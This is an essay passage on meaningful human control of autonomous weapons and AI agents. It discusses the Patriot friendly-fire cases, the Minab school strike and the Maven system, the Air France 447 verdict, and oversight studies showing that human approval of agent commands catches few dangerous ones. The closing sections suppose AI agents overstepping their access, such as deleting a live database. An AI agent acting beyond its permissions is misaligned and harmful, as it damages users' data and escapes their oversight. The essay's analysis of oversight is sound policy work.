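Fugger, a major who wrote the paper as a student at the Canadian Forces College, proposes adopting an institution from aviation, the Canadian military's airworthiness program. The program is a set of rules and offices meant to keep military aircraft acceptably safe. Authorized people must do the work in accredited organizations, following accepted standards and approved procedures. The head of the air force has overall authority. One office is responsible for design and maintenance, another for flying and training, and a third investigates when something goes wrong.

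The program doesn't require every aircraft to be as safe as possible. A commander may take more risk to accomplish a mission, but someone with the necessary authority has to assess that risk and formally accept it.

Fugger would build a similar program for autonomous weapons, with a senior officer supervising it. A civilian technical authority would check that the software worked as intended, because few military personnel specialize in AI and those who do soon move to other posts. Up to five senior officers would be responsible for how their branches used the weapons. Before a mission, staff would estimate how likely each hazard was, how bad it would be and what could reduce it, and a commander with the right level of authority would decide whether to go ahead. A weapon that learns may become less safe during a mission, so staff might have to repeat the assessment often.

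This approach would make it easier to hold people accountable, because if a weapon killed the wrong people, there would be a record of who had approved the software, who had trained the crew and who had accepted the risk. The approach also wouldn't depend on an operator staying alert.

Fugger's program could approve a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Fugger sets aside the question of whether machines should take lives, and would let a commander accept even an extremely high risk if the military benefit seemed greater. An air force has good reason to protect the crew and passengers, who bear much of the risk in aviation, but the risk from a weapon may fall on foreign civilians while the officer who accepts it gets the military advantage. The armed forces would also approve their own weapons, and although Fugger describes the program's accident investigators, the plan for weapons gives nobody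 that job. The program would therefore lack an outside regulator and an investigator, two of the institutions that have made civil aviation's rules effective.

### Does control have to come at the moment of attack?

Fugger's proposal fits the view of several governments that people can control a weapon through its design, testing and deployment, without deciding on each attack as it happens. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a Dutch version, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. The CCW's expert group, which works by consensus, agreed in 2019 that people can exercise responsibility in various ways across a weapon's life cycle. The chair's summary of the group's 2020 discussions, which Puscas reprints, adds that effective control need not mean direct manual control. It also warns that requiring people to be able to deactivate a weapon might go beyond what governments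 require of weapons they already use.

There are good reasons for this view. Every weapon has some point after which people can't intervene, as when an artillery shell is fired. The flight-deck research also gives the view some support, because if people are poor at monitoring and at sudden takeovers, it makes sense to use their judgment earlier, when they have time to think. Claude Code's users seem to do this already, since they reject far more plans than individual commands.

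Critics reply that the situation can change after planning ends. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the Dutch approach is little help when a weapon looks for targets nobody identified beforehand, and is especially troubling where civilians are present. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human input can't substitute for control while a weapon is in use, and that designers may have to slow weapons down enough for people to intervene.

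Human control over a weapon depends largely on how long it operates after the last human decision and how much can change in that time. An interceptor that flies for a few seconds in a known area does roughly what its operator decided. Puscas notes that some weapons may attack hours, days or even weeks after activation. A commander who releases such a weapon over a town cannot know who will be in the street when it fires.

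*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, offers a way to combine the two views. It proposes limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack, limits on where people may use it, and requirements for human supervision. The first two work even if the supervisor has stopped paying attention, but only if the weapon stays within them, which requires testing and a fairly predictable machine.

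### Is the phrase too vague to bind anyone?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become "an empty platitude". The phrase might seem to settle the problem while only moving the argument to the word "meaningful". A year earlier, according to CNAS (2014), UNIDIR considered the concept a useful way to discuss autonomous weapons but not a solution to the questions they raise. Article 36's longer list helps, but as Fugger observes, it doesn't settle how predictable a weapon must be or how quickly a person must be able to act.

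The United States uses a different formula. Its 2012 directive required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Fugger reads "appropriate" as allowing the level to vary with the situation, and "judgment" as allowing a person to activate a weapon without controlling what it does next. The directive came out five months before Article 36's paper, although Fugger calls the US formula an adaptation of meaningful human control.

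"Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and choosing between the two phrases doesn't settle much by itself. But the American directive also required senior officials to review a lethal autonomous weapon before its development and again before it entered service.

Vague terms can still bind people if somebody has the authority to interpret them. "Human-centered automation" was a vague phrase too, but airlines didn't have to settle its meaning, because regulators had turned the general aim of safe flight into specific requirements. No international body has that power over weapons, so a treaty would have to contain more of the detail, perhaps including rules like Amoroso and Tamburrini's. Governments find the detail hardest to agree on.

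### Where the diplomacy stands

Pressure for a treaty grew during 2026. In August the ICRC judged that the expert group's draft gave governments enough to start negotiating binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries then asked for a draft treaty text by the end of 2027, and that a Peruvian diplomat due to chair one of the conference's committees proposed 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

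The CCW's members met in Geneva the following month for a review conference, which is held every five years. Because they decide by consensus, a few opponents can block a proposal that most members support. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

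On 21 November governments settled on a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but they won't decide whether it will be legally binding until the drafting is finished. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

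Governments agree that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. But according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), there are still almost no binding international standards specifically for them.

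## Does the comparison with the flight deck hold for weapons in use?

The UN study of weapon interfaces drew its lessons from cockpits and cars and did not test them on weapon crews. Armies have used highly automated air defenses in combat for decades, and that experience provides something close to a test.

The best documented example is the Patriot, a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the attack, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer told John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes,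 where friendly aircraft also fly.

When the Army first fielded the Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that came too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army was confident in the system after the war, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

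Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq as it descended toward an air base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

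The Patriot crew could not see why the symbol was wrong. The Patriot's computer used a very broad definition of an anti-radiation missile, meant to cover models from around the world, and a descending Tornado fit it. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit didn't show. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air.

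The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Either way, the crew had little time to investigate. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

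After this, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't shoot until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

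This was the kind of mode error that Sarter and Woods studied in cockpits. The order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had just added a human step before firing as a safeguard, and that step created a new way to fire by accident.

### What the inquiries concluded

US Patriots fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, so two of the 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. Yet the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defense a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused coalition forces any damage or loss of life.

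The board also explained how a system that rarely made errors could still have such a bad record. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions past some 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even one error per million observations would endanger a few aircraft. The batteries had only nine real missiles to shoot at, so those few errors made up a large share of the engagements. The Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

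The board called for more operator control, better information sharing between air defenses, and repairs to the identification system, which had already performed poorly in training exercises. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles were to blame. Some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry considered the Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

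Hawley's 2007 report describes tests before the war that showed the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers didn't fully fix this, and operator training never covered it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

Much of this fits the flight-deck research closely. Hawley had applied that research to air defense in an unpublished 1992 paper, and 12 years later an investigator told him he had predicted everything that happened. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a later version of the paper, draws on Parasuraman's work and Sheridan's ten levels. But "complacency" may be the wrong word for the crews' trust, because the Army had taught them to trust.

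The evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the diagnosis. In 2006 the Army tested new software and a new command post designed to give people more effective control. Crews in the test still shot down friendly aircraft far too often, partly because their training was again inadequate. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script, and had come to doubt that anyone knew what training would be adequate.

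### Cummings's case for certification

Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who adapted the fan-out formula for drones, disagrees that people should simply have had more control. Her article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), written for Technology and Society, compares two attacks in which people made the decisions and got them wrong.

On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying allied officers and Kurdish personnel across northern Iraq, where the United States was enforcing a no-fly zone as part of Operation Provide Comfort. Two F-15 pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a US radar plane had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the F-15s didn't know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the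 deaths.

No machine chose the target or recommended firing. The pilots were fully in control in any ordinary sense, and could have held their fire.

In the other case, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The strike hit the coordinates the CIA had supplied, but they were wrong, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake.

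Cummings separates these cases by how uncertain the target is. When a target appears suddenly and may be moving, people have to decide quickly with poor information, and they tend to overlook evidence that doesn't fit. Even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and act. She thinks putting people in this position is "very far from meaningful human control". When the target is a building on a map, planners may have days or weeks, and the most important human decision is approving the target. A Tomahawk cruise missile can then hit the building more accurately than a tired or frightened pilot could.

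She therefore proposes what she calls meaningful human certification, in two layers. In the first, a senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. In the second, the manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove that the weapon identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and follows the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances. She would also end US arms manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks commanders would be obliged to use a weapon that passed, because requiring a human decision at the last moment would kill more people by mistake.

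She did not think weapons that rely on machine learning could pass. The vision systems of 2019 could fail to recognize a school bus lying on its side, and she wanted people to keep identifying moving targets until the technology improved. It has since improved a great deal, but she also admitted that nobody knew how to certify such a system, because engineers couldn't predict when it would make a mistake. Better average performance doesn't by itself make those mistakes predictable.

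### Objections to replacing control with certification

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air defense systems and concluded that human control at the point of use is decisive, and more important than anything people do during development. This is nearly the opposite of Cummings's conclusion, although they agree with Cummings that control has often become empty, because automation has left operators with jobs that are "minimal but impossibly complex". They want international law to require that operators understand how the system makes its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses; that they understand the situation; and that they be able to scrutinize the system's choice instead of over-trusting it.

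The Tornado case gives Bode and Watts's position some support. The Patriot crew met none of the three conditions, and the British inquiry thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognize the aircraft as friendly, so the failure can't show that a well-informed operator would be useless. Provide Comfort is harder to reconcile with their position. Those pilots understood their own aircraft and had no automated recommendation to over-trust, but they lacked the one piece of information they needed.

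The Patriot's history also counts against relying on official approval. The Army fielded it even though its testers had seen the misclassifications. After the 2006 test, according to Hawley, the problems with crews and training were mostly ignored in the request to release the new software. An army that needs a weapon has a strong incentive to approve it. Cummings would answer that this is why the criteria should be strict and international, but no existing body could enforce them.

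Her standard also depends on which people the weapon is compared with. A machine could easily outperform a crew that is badly trained and has no working radio link. That might be a reason to field the machine, or to train the crew and fix the radio.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Air Force Times cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168, more than 100 of them children under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

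Planners for the Iran war used the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. The system combines intelligence from many sources and lets military staff select targets and plan strikes on one screen. It is not an autonomous weapon. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes it as condensing hours or days of work into minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

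Press accounts of the cause put the emphasis in different places:

- Semafor's sources blamed people and old data. Reviewers who didn't compare recent satellite images with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.
- CNN's sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account, in which the software for developing targets had such alerts built in.
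- Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal inquiry in September. According to Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a Russian summary, the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Another summary, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), adds that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

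Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a human made the final decision, but he was not reporting a finding.

These accounts can all be true. If Maven drew on a database that still listed the school as part of the base, it could have recommended the site while working as designed. A reviewer who consulted the same database would then have confirmed the recommendation, so the second check would have added little. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, people trusted the software too little in that respect, which complicates the charge of over-reliance.

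The Pentagon could settle some of this, but it has not published the findings of the investigation it opened in March, so nobody outside the government can say how much Maven contributed. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Members of Congress called for the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but they were still unpublished on 26 November, when Newsweek ran *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

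The pace of the campaign is better established. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Planners can prepare a target list long before a war, so the rate of strikes doesn't show how quickly people made decisions. But if checking each target properly took a hypothetical two hours, checking 1,000 would take 2,000 hours of work.

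Minab is an awkward case for Cummings. The weapons were reportedly Tomahawks and the target was a building that had stood for years, so this was the kind of attack for which she trusted automation most. The missiles seem to have been accurate. As in Belgrade, the failure came earlier, when people approved the target. That supports her view of where the important decision lies, but it also shows that a fixed target can be much more uncertain than it looks on a map.

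### How does combat differ from flying?

As far as is known, nobody was trying to deceive the crews or planners in any of these cases. Ice blocks an airspeed probe by chance, but an enemy studies a weapon and looks for ways to fool it. In combat, the predictability that Billings wanted also helps an opponent who has learned the weapon's rules. The risk of deception strengthens the case for keeping people involved, because they may suspect a trick that no tester thought of. The advantage is modest, since commanders have fallen for decoys throughout history.

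Target identity is also uncertain in a way that altitude isn't. A pilot who doubts one instrument can usually check another. The people who approved the Minab strike needed to know what the building was being used for, which they couldn't learn from any measurement of its position. Someone who looked up the school's website might have saved the children. Uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for human judgment when the person has separate information and time to use it, but weakens it when the operator sees only the machine's symbol, as the Patriot crew did, because approval then adds very little.

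Weapons also differ from flight-deck automation because they are meant to cause harm. A weapon that works perfectly still kills people, so somebody has to decide whether the killing is justified as well as whether the machine is working. If Amoroso and Tamburrini are right that deciding whether killing is justified takes a moral agent, this difference strengthens the case for human control, however few mistakes the machine makes.

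The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that this reassurance may be false, because working with such systems changes the moral judgment that people are supposed to contribute. The systems present human beings as data points to classify and process, set a fast pace, and produce output that looks objective. Operators gradually come to think in the same terms, so they ask whether a target meets the criteria and stop asking whether they should attack it.

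This goes beyond automation bias, because on Schwarz's account the operator would lose something even if the machine's answer were factually correct. None of the experiments on pilots or students tests this, and people dehumanized their enemies long before computers existed. Distance from danger may also leave a drone operator calmer and more able to reflect than a pilot under fire. But if Schwarz is even partly right, requiring an operator to press an approval button preserves less human judgment than its supporters hope. Her argument weakens the case for that kind of control and suggests giving operators fewer targets and more time, but it does not support removing them.

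Feedback is much scarcer in war than in aviation. Airlines make millions of flights a year, while Patriots fired at 11 targets in the whole 2003 invasion. Even if all 11 had been enemy missiles, the true error rate could still have been as high as 24%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Simulators help, but Hawley warns that they are least useful for the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene. The lack of feedback weakens the case for relying on an operator's experience, but it weakens the case for relying on certification at least as much, because certification needs the same data.

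Finally, an airline crew that distrusts the automation can usually disconnect it and fly by hand. A Patriot crew under attack has no equivalent. If they fire, they may kill a friendly pilot, and if they wait, a missile may hit the troops they are protecting. After a Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriots needed to stop.

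In defense against incoming missiles, the lack of a safe option weakens the case for having a human approve each shot, especially when many missiles arrive at once. A planned strike on a building is different because the people in charge can nearly always delay it. No public evidence so far suggests that the attack on Minab was too urgent to wait for someone to compare two satellite photographs.

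## When can an overseer fairly be held responsible?

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had the authority to fire, but very little of the information they needed to decide whether they should. By Billings's reasoning, this was a fault in the system, because a person who is responsible must also have command and the means to exercise it. Under a US federal rule quoted in Elish (2019), *Moral Crumple Zones*, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Billings considered this authority essentially unlimited, and thought the law granted it so that pilots could fulfill their responsibility.

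He also wrote in 1991 that engineers could almost build a machine like Hal, the computer that turns against its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but that it would be unacceptable "as long as human operators remain responsible for the outcome." That particular objection would no longer apply if somebody else took on the responsibility.

Billings raised the same objection to plans for air traffic controllers to rely on automated conflict detection while remaining responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Dekker recalls that Billings had also found systems that limited controllers' authority without making this obvious to them, so he didn't consider formal authority enough. Dekker calls the problem ethical as well as technical.

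### How oversight rules reverse the argument

Billings argued that anyone who makes a person responsible for a system must give that person the information, time and power to act. But when a law or company policy requires a human overseer, the organization can simply appoint one, and everyone can then treat the appointment as evidence that the system is under control. Nobody has to show that the overseer could have stopped anything. The EU's AI Act will at least require overseers of high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority, but it sets no examination.

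Elish cites Tesla's 2015 proposal to require drivers to approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. A step like this may remind the driver to look in the mirror. It also makes the lane change the driver's decision, even if the driver didn't look.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

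Elish's main aviation case is Air France 447. American news reports focused on the crew's confusion. Only in the second half of its account did CNN mention that Airbus already knew the probes could ice over and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The cockpit design also made it harder for the two copilots to work together. One pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. Elish contrasts the coverage of the crash with a 1986 newspaper article about the Airbus A320, in which an aviation expert promised that the plane's computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot."

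Elish thinks certification makes this kind of blame likely. Under the standards she describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. Regulators certified the autopilot as software, but nobody certified the handover between it and the crew.

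She writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't examine legal liability in detail. She also doesn't argue that operators are always innocent. The Air France crew made serious errors, and other Airbus crews had kept control in similar conditions.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses when technicians quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands. The machine indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose, so they gave it again. Press reports blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault, and that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain.

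The nearest human is therefore most at risk of unfair blame when news reports come out before the inquiry, and when it looks as if that person could have prevented the accident. An approval button increases this risk because the overseer could always have refused.

### The 2026 verdict on Air France 447

Seventeen years after the crash, the Paris appeals court shifted much of the blame to Airbus and Air France. On 21 May 2026, it convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

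*Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris' summary of the faults, lists four by Airbus and two by Air France. Airbus had not provided a cockpit message that explained the cause of the failure within seconds of its start, and it had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident. It had rated the loss of airspeed readings as "major", when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft, and it had been slow to warn airlines. Air France had trained its crews poorly for this failure and had not learned enough from similar incidents its own pilots reported in 2008 and 2009. Most of these faults concern information or training, and Billings thought a commander must have both.

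The court rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash and, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), held the companies "solely and entirely responsible." However, the summary of faults describes each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the deaths. This description leaves room for the pilots' errors to have contributed too, and it fits the evidence better.

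The case also shows how hard it is to trace responsibility to a company. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) objected that the new judgment contradicted the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Both companies said they would appeal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) puts the fines at a few minutes of either company's revenue. Reaching this judgment took a two-year search of the ocean floor, an official investigation and two trials, and few people who approve a bad command from an AI agent can expect a similar effort.

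### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Elish is concerned with what happens after an accident, while Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, looks at what happens before an organization adopts a system. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm. An agency that couldn't defend a flawed algorithm on its own merits can make it look acceptable by adding a human reviewer. If the algorithm then hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

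Some of the obstacles are ordinary. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's comment on automated spam protection, in which he notes that overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

Before adopting an algorithm, Green would require an agency to show that using one is appropriate at all and to produce empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process. This restores the direction of Billings's argument, because the agency must show that overseers have the means to do the job before relying on them.

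Anthropic's test of whether people block dangerous commands is the kind of evidence a government agency would need. If reviewers block as few dangerous commands as they did in that test, the human check should not be the main safeguard. But Green's proposal is for governments. When someone installs an agent at home, no agency has to justify the choice to the public. Some human reviewers are worth keeping even if they catch few errors, for instance because someone who has lost a benefit can appeal to them.

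### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of the control needed for responsibility on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia may stop someone from responding to reasons, and brainwashing gives someone a way of deciding that is not their own. The paper extends the theory to decisions that people make through machines, which gives two conditions for meaningful human control.

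The first condition, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a commander doesn't want to attack if children are present. The system would have to detect any children who were there and hold fire, without reporting children when there were none. A good record doesn't prove that a system passes this test. One image classifier seemed excellent at telling wolves from huskies until researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background.

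The reasons a system tracks can be those of someone other than its operator. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws even if its passenger is in a hurry, so it tracks legislators' reasons.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it might have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. A person can be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having decided to drink and drive.

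The same person needs to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This creates a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. In practice, people will probably still look for somebody to blame, and the operator is the easiest person to find, so a responsibility gap can easily produce a moral crumple zone.

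The two conditions are demanding in some ways, but they don't guarantee good behavior, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both. A company might also try to satisfy the tracing condition by training one employee and giving that person a title. Because the conditions require only one suitable person, they don't determine how to divide blame among several people.

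### The airline captain

An airline captain usually meets both conditions. The aircraft follows the flight plan and changes course when the captain changes the plan. The captain has trained on that type of aircraft and knows that the pilot in command is legally responsible.

Individual parts of an aircraft can fail to track the facts or the pilot's reasons. The stall warning on Air France 447 didn't track the facts, because it stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS tracked neither the facts nor the captain's reasons, and the captain couldn't have understood why without knowing that MCAS existed. Responsibility for that failure traces back to Boeing, where people knew how the system worked.

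Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a similar conclusion in general terms. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand that an aircraft will let them do what they ought to do, but they can't inspect everything and must rely on engineers and mechanics. Designers have a duty not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult. A captain who skips a check that was possible can fairly be held responsible for the result, but not one from whom the manufacturer withheld the necessary information.

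### The user approving an agent's commands

For the user of an AI agent, the tracking test is whether the user would have blocked a command if it had been dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, people would still have approved it about six times in seven. The approval step therefore responded only weakly to users' reasons, even though every command needed their consent. The automatic classifier did much better, but it applies its developer's judgment of what is dangerous, so an agent's behavior may track the developer's reasons more closely than the user's.

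AI agents pose a tracing problem similar to that of the programmers and commanders. Users may know they will be blamed but not understand the command. The developer understands the agent better but may count on users to catch its mistakes. If the agent's behavior is learned, even the developer can't predict each action, but it can measure how often the agent oversteps its limits. That may be enough understanding to make the developer responsible for releasing the agent with a given level of access.

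Users can also become responsible through an earlier choice, as a drunk driver does. An experienced developer who turns off permission prompts and gives an agent the password to a live database has knowingly created the danger. It would be harsh to judge a beginner as severely for accepting a default setting.

"Responsible" can also mean having to pay for the damage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some kinds of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A freelancer whose AI agent deletes a client's files might fairly owe the client compensation without deserving much blame, and might then have a fair claim against the agent's developer.

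### The weapon operator with seconds to veto

An overseer with only a few seconds may have time to press a button but can rarely find out whether the computer is wrong. In the Tornado case, the Patriot's classification didn't track whether the target was an enemy, which was what its commanders cared about. The crew could hold fire, but that couldn't make up for the problem because they had no better information.

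The crew also met only half of the requirements for tracing, since they presumably knew they would have to answer for firing but had not been trained on the system's misclassifications. Testers had seen these errors before the war, so responsibility traces more plausibly to those who knew about them and fielded the system anyway. It would be much fairer to hold an operator responsible for letting the weapon fire after a clear warning that a friendly aircraft was approaching.

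The commander isn't necessarily the right person to hold responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it will be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Official procedures may require commanders to judge all of this, but they can't do so until someone has taught them to understand the weapon's limits well.

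### Does a named person take more care?

One could reply that this sets the bar too high. Even an overseer with limited control may be worth naming as responsible, because people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* favors human oversight partly because the accountable person then has to ensure that somebody evaluates the best sources of information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing not only to identify a culprit but to help ensure that people are able and motivated to prevent harm. They warn that relying on computers can weaken the sense of responsibility.

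Some evidence on coding agents fits this view. In Dhanorkar's study, the developer who read every line of the agent's code did so because colleagues were counting on it. Anthropic's testers might have been more careful if a colleague's work had been at risk.

But motivation doesn't give an overseer more time or information. The pilots of Air France 447 had their own lives at stake, and the plane still crashed. Blame can also discourage people from admitting mistakes, which is why aviation has confidential reporting. A company that punishes every bad approval will probably hear about fewer of them.

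The motive is most useful where a careful person can change the outcome. A designer who accepts this view should make a named person responsible for decisions that allow time for thought, such as approving a plan, choosing what an agent may access or releasing a weapon into a particular area. That person should be able to refuse without penalty and should have few enough cases to consider each one. The same blame produces much less care when the person is responsible for the last click before a command runs, or for a veto that must be used within five seconds.

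### Sharing responsibility

Responsibility can also be divided among makers, deployers and users. The French verdict found the manufacturer and the airline separately at fault, each for failures in what it had controlled. A company and an operator can likewise both be held responsible if both contributed to the harm.

People who share responsibility with many others may not feel responsible themselves. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the Therac-25, where the large number of programmers and executives involved obscured the responsibility of the key individuals. Shared responsibility works better if each party has specific duties before anything goes wrong.

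If an agent deletes a company's live database, more than one party could be responsible. The agent's developer should answer for it if the permission prompt hid what the command would do, the employer if it had one person supervising dozens of agents, and the user if they had ignored a clear instruction to keep the agent away from that database.

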